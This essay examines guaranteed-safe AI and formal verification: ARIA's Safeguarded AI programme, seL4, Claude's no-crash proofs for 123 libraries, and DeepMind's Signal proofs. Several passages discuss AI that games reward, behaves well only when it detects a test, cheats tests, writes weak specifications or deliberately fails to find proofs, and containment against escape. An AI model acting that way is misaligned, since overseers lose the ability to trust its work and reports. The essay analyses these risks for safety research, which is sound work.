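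Ammann suggested an intermediate approach. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair would let the virus in. This would be a sound over-approximation, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It requires far less than simulating a body, though Ammann agrees that it is beyond present capabilities. It also doesn't cover other routes to harm, such as the one Dickson had mentioned, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

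Omohundro's version is the one that engineers could plausibly build, because it requires a proof that something is on the list rather than a proof that it is harmless. This is easy to prove because people have already made the difficult judgement about what belongs on the list.

### Exploiting human psychology

No such list exists for everything an AI might say to a person. Ammann describes guaranteed safe AI as a way to use systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had studied program synthesis asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of the human mind, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A cautious model of a reader would have to include every reaction that any text might provoke, which is almost everything people can do, so hardly any message would be provably safe.

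Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Proving this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black box, so people would still need to understand the AI's internals.

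The best reply is to avoid the conversation and accept a formal solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution is correct. Ammann proposes the same remedy for hidden messages. The commenter anticipated this reply and asked what share of economically valuable work could be done that way. Ammann's published defence contains no estimate. The restriction suits a sorting program or a schedule with a single best answer, but not a legal opinion or a conversation with a patient.

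### A proof about an alignment method

The hardest case for the proposal is one that its supporters might most want to cover. Suppose an AI invents a new way of training other AI systems, no researcher can follow why it works, and it comes with a machine-checked proof that the resulting systems are aligned, meaning roughly that they reliably pursue what people intend. The theorem would have a form like this:

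for every permitted network N and dataset D, Aligned(Train(N, D))

The checker can confirm the proof only for a particular definition of "Aligned", and no formal definition is generally accepted. The AI or its users would have to choose one, and all the available definitions leave out something important.

The theorem might state that training brings the system close to the highest possible score on some reward function. That claim is precise but leaves open whether the reward function captures what people want. Learning the function from human behaviour doesn't settle this because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, most sources of data fit many different reward functions, even when the data is unlimited. A system can also score well in training by pursuing a different aim that happens to earn the same reward, such as gaining control of the reward itself.

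Another theorem might bound how often the system breaks a rule on inputs drawn from a given distribution. This statistical guarantee is useful, but it no longer applies if the distribution changes, and a system that behaves well only when it detects a test could satisfy it.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more ambitious option, which treats the human and the AI as partners in a game. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from the human's behaviour. One could try to prove that the AI benefits the human in this game. The proof would depend on a mathematical account of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, and that account may not fit people who act on impulse or misunderstand their own interests.

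In each case a researcher could skip the proof and even the method, but would still have to decide whether the definition matches what "aligned" means. Making that judgment is a large part of the problem that alignment research set out to solve. A system that does nothing could satisfy a definition such as "never causes harm", much as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. A proof would be useful for narrower purposes, such as showing that the training code carries out the method as described, and would be far more valuable if researchers agreed on a definition.

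Advocates can fairly reply that they never promised this. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI aims to contain a highly advanced system and get useful work out of it, not to shape its goals. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that work can start before anyone can formalise "Don't harm humans", because properties that are easy to specify, especially in computer security, would already make AI safer. Even so, a proof can't currently show that an alignment method works if people can't understand the method.

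### Letting AI write the specification

Since specifications are the bottleneck, an obvious step is to have AI write them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. But if an AI misunderstands a request, it may write a program and a specification that share the misunderstanding, and the proof will still succeed. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) states that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

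In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of specifications and found about a quarter too weak or badly translated. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the circular case directly in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave three AI models 903 faulty programs that people had written for programming contests, each with its original task, and asked for a formal specification without telling them that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't do what the task requires.

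Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other attempts were harmless because verification still failed or the specification was not valid code. But the verification tool accepted between 33 and 83 of the faulty programs, depending on the model. More than half of the specifications in these cases had copied the program's mistake, including 27 of the 33 from GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test.

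In one task with a correct program, copying the code made the specification easier to prove. The task defines a shape step by step, each version adding a border of cells to the one before, and asks for the number of cells in version n. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a specification that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the tool proved it at once. When it was also given the task, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition. This was closer to what the task's author meant, but the tool could not prove it. Selecting specifications by whether they pass therefore favours those that repeat the code.

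The one-in-four figure probably understates what AI can do, because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning. They also could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been faithful. Repeated rounds of feedback raised the overall success rate from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 got slightly worse in the later rounds.

Splitting the check between two models helps more. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model translated a specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compared the translation with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described a list without its *last* element, which made the error obvious. Across four formal languages, the method scored 88% to 93%, averaging the share of good specifications it accepted and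 the share of bad ones it caught. A single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%. When the translator could see the request, the share of bad specifications caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the translator described what it expected to find.

The specifications were short, the researchers had introduced most of the errors on purpose, and a stronger judge did almost as well without the translation step. The method still missed about one in twenty of the 182 bad specifications for programs, all of which had passed formal verification.

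AI help is circular when people have to trust the AI's report because they can't check it. If an AI reports that a sorting specification allows the empty list as the output for [3, 1, 3], a person can confirm this in seconds, but they would have to trust a report that the specification has no such faults. Ammann's plans for ARIA rely mostly on help that people can check. They include tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and others that help the people affected work out what they want and how much risk they will accept.

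Counterexamples reveal flaws in a specification only if people can recognise them. Everyone can see that an empty list is not a sorted version of [3, 1, 3]. A counterexample to a definition of "aligned" might be months of decisions by an AI running a company, and reviewers could disagree about whether anything in them had gone wrong.

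## What has been built and what it shows

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to show gatekeepers working in real industries. A gatekeeper lets an AI's output take effect only if its proof passes the check. Ammann recounts that the plan in early 2024 was to have frontier AI do valuable work in safety-critical businesses under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. David Dalrymple directed the programme, which has £59m and ends in late 2027. Some teams would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, others would train AI systems to use the tools, and others would try out the results in industry.

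The programme dropped the training of AI systems first. In November 2025, shortly before the application deadline, Dalrymple cancelled ARIA's competition for this work. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had meant to fund. He would probably have rejected every applicant if the competition had gone ahead.

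ARIA next cut back the industrial part of the programme. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk models openly available, but by early 2026 ARIA considered that hypothesis false. It dropped a planned second round of industrial projects, though the first round continued. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then became its director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser.

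Under Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the £18m meant for machine learning went to the tools instead. The programme also gave up much of its original political aim, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now tries to make society more resilient to powerful AI, starting with cybersecurity. AI is making attackers more capable, and Dalrymple expected results to come faster in information technology than in physical industries. His leading example was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

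Eight cybersecurity projects share £22m. ARIA's call for these projects included the slogan "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In one project, Keystone, researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland want to build verified software for the servers that run language models. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a fault in such a server could take the service down, or leak one customer's queries to another when both share a chip.

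The slogan is right about a finished proof, but Ammann acknowledges that how much people gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". An uncooperative AI could fail to find proofs it was able to find, or draft specifications with convenient gaps, and people would get much less useful work from it. ARIA therefore monitors whether alignment methods still work on more capable models, and whether it can assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

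### seL4 and HACMS

Formal verification of real software is much older than the ARIA programme, but it used to take years of expert labour. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its developers proved that the code meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, about 435 lines of code per person-year, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years.

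The American military research agency DARPA then tested verified software against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers put verified flight software on a quadcopter, and Defense One (2025) reports that expert teams could not break into it. Verified components including seL4 also withstood sustained attack on other real systems, among them a helicopter with people on board. Defense One calls the quadcopter's software "unbreakable", which is an overstatement, since other attacks might still succeed. But because the attackers worked on real machines, they could have found errors in the assumptions about hardware and surroundings behind the proofs. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

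These results did not make formal verification common. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observed that even engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft seldom used it, and attributed this to the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

The closest test so far of relying on proofs that nobody reads came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in work with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

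The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library large numbers of random inputs and reports any crash. Google runs such tests continuously for many open-source projects in a service called OSS-Fuzz.

1. Take an existing fuzz test and compile it, together with the library code it uses, into instructions for RISC-V, a processor design.
2. Turn the test automatically into a theorem about the compiled program.
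3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.
4. Have Rocq's kernel check the proof against the theorem.

For a compiled program P, the theorem has roughly this form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally on x

Exiting normally means that the program does not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks. The proof covers all of the more than 2^500,000,000 inputs of that size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems for 239 tests in a few weeks.

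The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. One program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, but nobody could read either amount.

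Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory. These bugs are good evidence that the theorems were worth proving. If a program can crash on some input, the theorem is false, and an honest attempt to prove it will get stuck near the fault.

The chosen specification avoided most of the difficulties with AI-written ones. Nobody had to rely on Claude's idea of what each library was for, because the tests already existed and "exits normally" means much the same for every program. But the theorem covers very little. A library that ignored its input and stopped at once would satisfy it, as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. That hardly matters for unchanged code, which people already use and know to do something useful. It matters for Claude's repairs, because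 a patch could prevent a crash by rejecting valid files. A no-crash proof cannot replace human review of such a patch, although *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* claims that proof checking eliminates the need for human code review.

The proofs also assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux and the processor behave as modelled. They do not cover faults that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads library code as it starts, or when hardware misbehaves. They cover only the parts of a library that the test calls. Because the proofs are about compiled code, people need not trust the compiler, but each proof directly covers only the RISC-V version. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so they run different compiled code.

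Claude could not prove some of the programs. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those programs, the proofs for programs that needed no repairs, and previously unpublished trusted components. Outsiders can therefore rerun many of the checks and look for mistakes in the assumptions.

People wrote these libraries, so the main experiment did without human understanding of the proofs, but not of the software. A smaller experiment in the same project came closer to the advocates' full proposal. It produced a new interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard interpreter. The formal specification of those rules could have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 disagreements were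 known edge cases. The proof replaced reading the new interpreter, and the ordinary tests gave people a reason to believe the specification.

### A richer specification for Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind used AI provers to verify the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal against a requirement much stronger than not crashing. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs that, among other things, the two parties can be sure of each other's identity, someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and a conversation can become secure again after a theft. The proofs apply to unmodified code, compiled for the type of processor found in most phones.

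People guided an AI agent in writing the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved specification. The system is a working gatekeeper, but it only decides which proofs to accept and does not control what an AI does in the world.

| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
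|---|---|---|---|
| What the proofs cover | 8,700 lines of C | 239 compiled tests of 123 libraries | Signal's compiled reference code |
| Main requirement | The code meets its full specification | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million | About 6.5 million |
| Who wrote the proofs | Experts, over 20 person-years | Claude, in a few weeks | AI agents |

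The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules being correct. Those lines are only 0.4% of the size of the proofs, so people can skip nearly all the reading, but they are three times as long as the whole of seL4's code. For a requirement as complex as secure messaging, people still have to understand a substantial piece of expert work.

### The sceptics' practical objections

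In 2024 Andrew Dickson predicted that AI's help with formal verification would come too late. Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that both the need for formal methods and the technology behind them might soon change rapidly. He was right about software. Within about two years, work that would once have taken experts decades took a few weeks.

Dickson's main concern was the physical world, though, and there his prediction has held up better. A better prover does not supply missing measurements of human cells. ARIA's industrial projects have also moved more slowly than its software tools. The team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes, but is still working with companies to build and test its products. The rapid progress that made AI a good prover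 also put powerful models on the market before anyone had a gatekeeper ready for them. Omohundro himself expected a difficult transition to provably safe technology, possibly with "great hardship and loss of life". He wants engineers to design new systems that they can prove safe, instead of trying to verify existing ones.

Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. The word no longer fits AI-written proofs about software, which people can download and check. It still largely fits the original plan, in which a powerful AI does valuable work in the physical world behind a gatekeeper, with a world model good enough to justify the guarantee. ARIA cancelled the funding round meant to advance that plan.

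He also argued that an AI restricted to verified tasks could not compete with an unrestricted one. Ammann answers that guarantees can let AI do work it otherwise could not. Where a person must now supervise every step, a system with a proof could run faster and on a larger scale. Companies also lose money when they don't trust an AI enough to adopt it. Some commercial evidence supports this view. Defense One reports that Amazon Web Services uses mathematical reasoning about its cloud systems partly because it speeds up deployment and reduces errors. But Amazon chose the components where proofs were useful, whereas a strict gatekeeper would require it to give up everything it could not verify. Making proofs easier to produce reduces the disadvantage of the restriction on tasks that people can specify, but not on others. ARIA's retreat from seeking international agreement suggests that competing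 developers will not accept the restriction voluntarily soon.

Hatfield-Dodds's remaining objection is that secure software is not a plan for AI safety. Dalrymple sees it as part of one, because general AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and verified systems would be harder to break into. They would also help against an AI that tried to escape its restrictions, and ARIA is funding work on containing agents. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple added that AI developers could use proof checkers in training. A model can cheat a set of tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof checker would reject that solution. This is an advantage when people supply the specification, but a model that wrote its own could still earn the reward by writing a weak one.

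These replies show that secure software can reduce some of the risks from AI, but the goal in the founding papers was broader. An AI can also cause harm while doing what it is allowed to do, such as giving bad advice to someone who trusts it. A perfectly verified server of the kind Keystone is trying to build would keep customers' queries apart and stay online, but it would not stop the AI from giving harmful answers.
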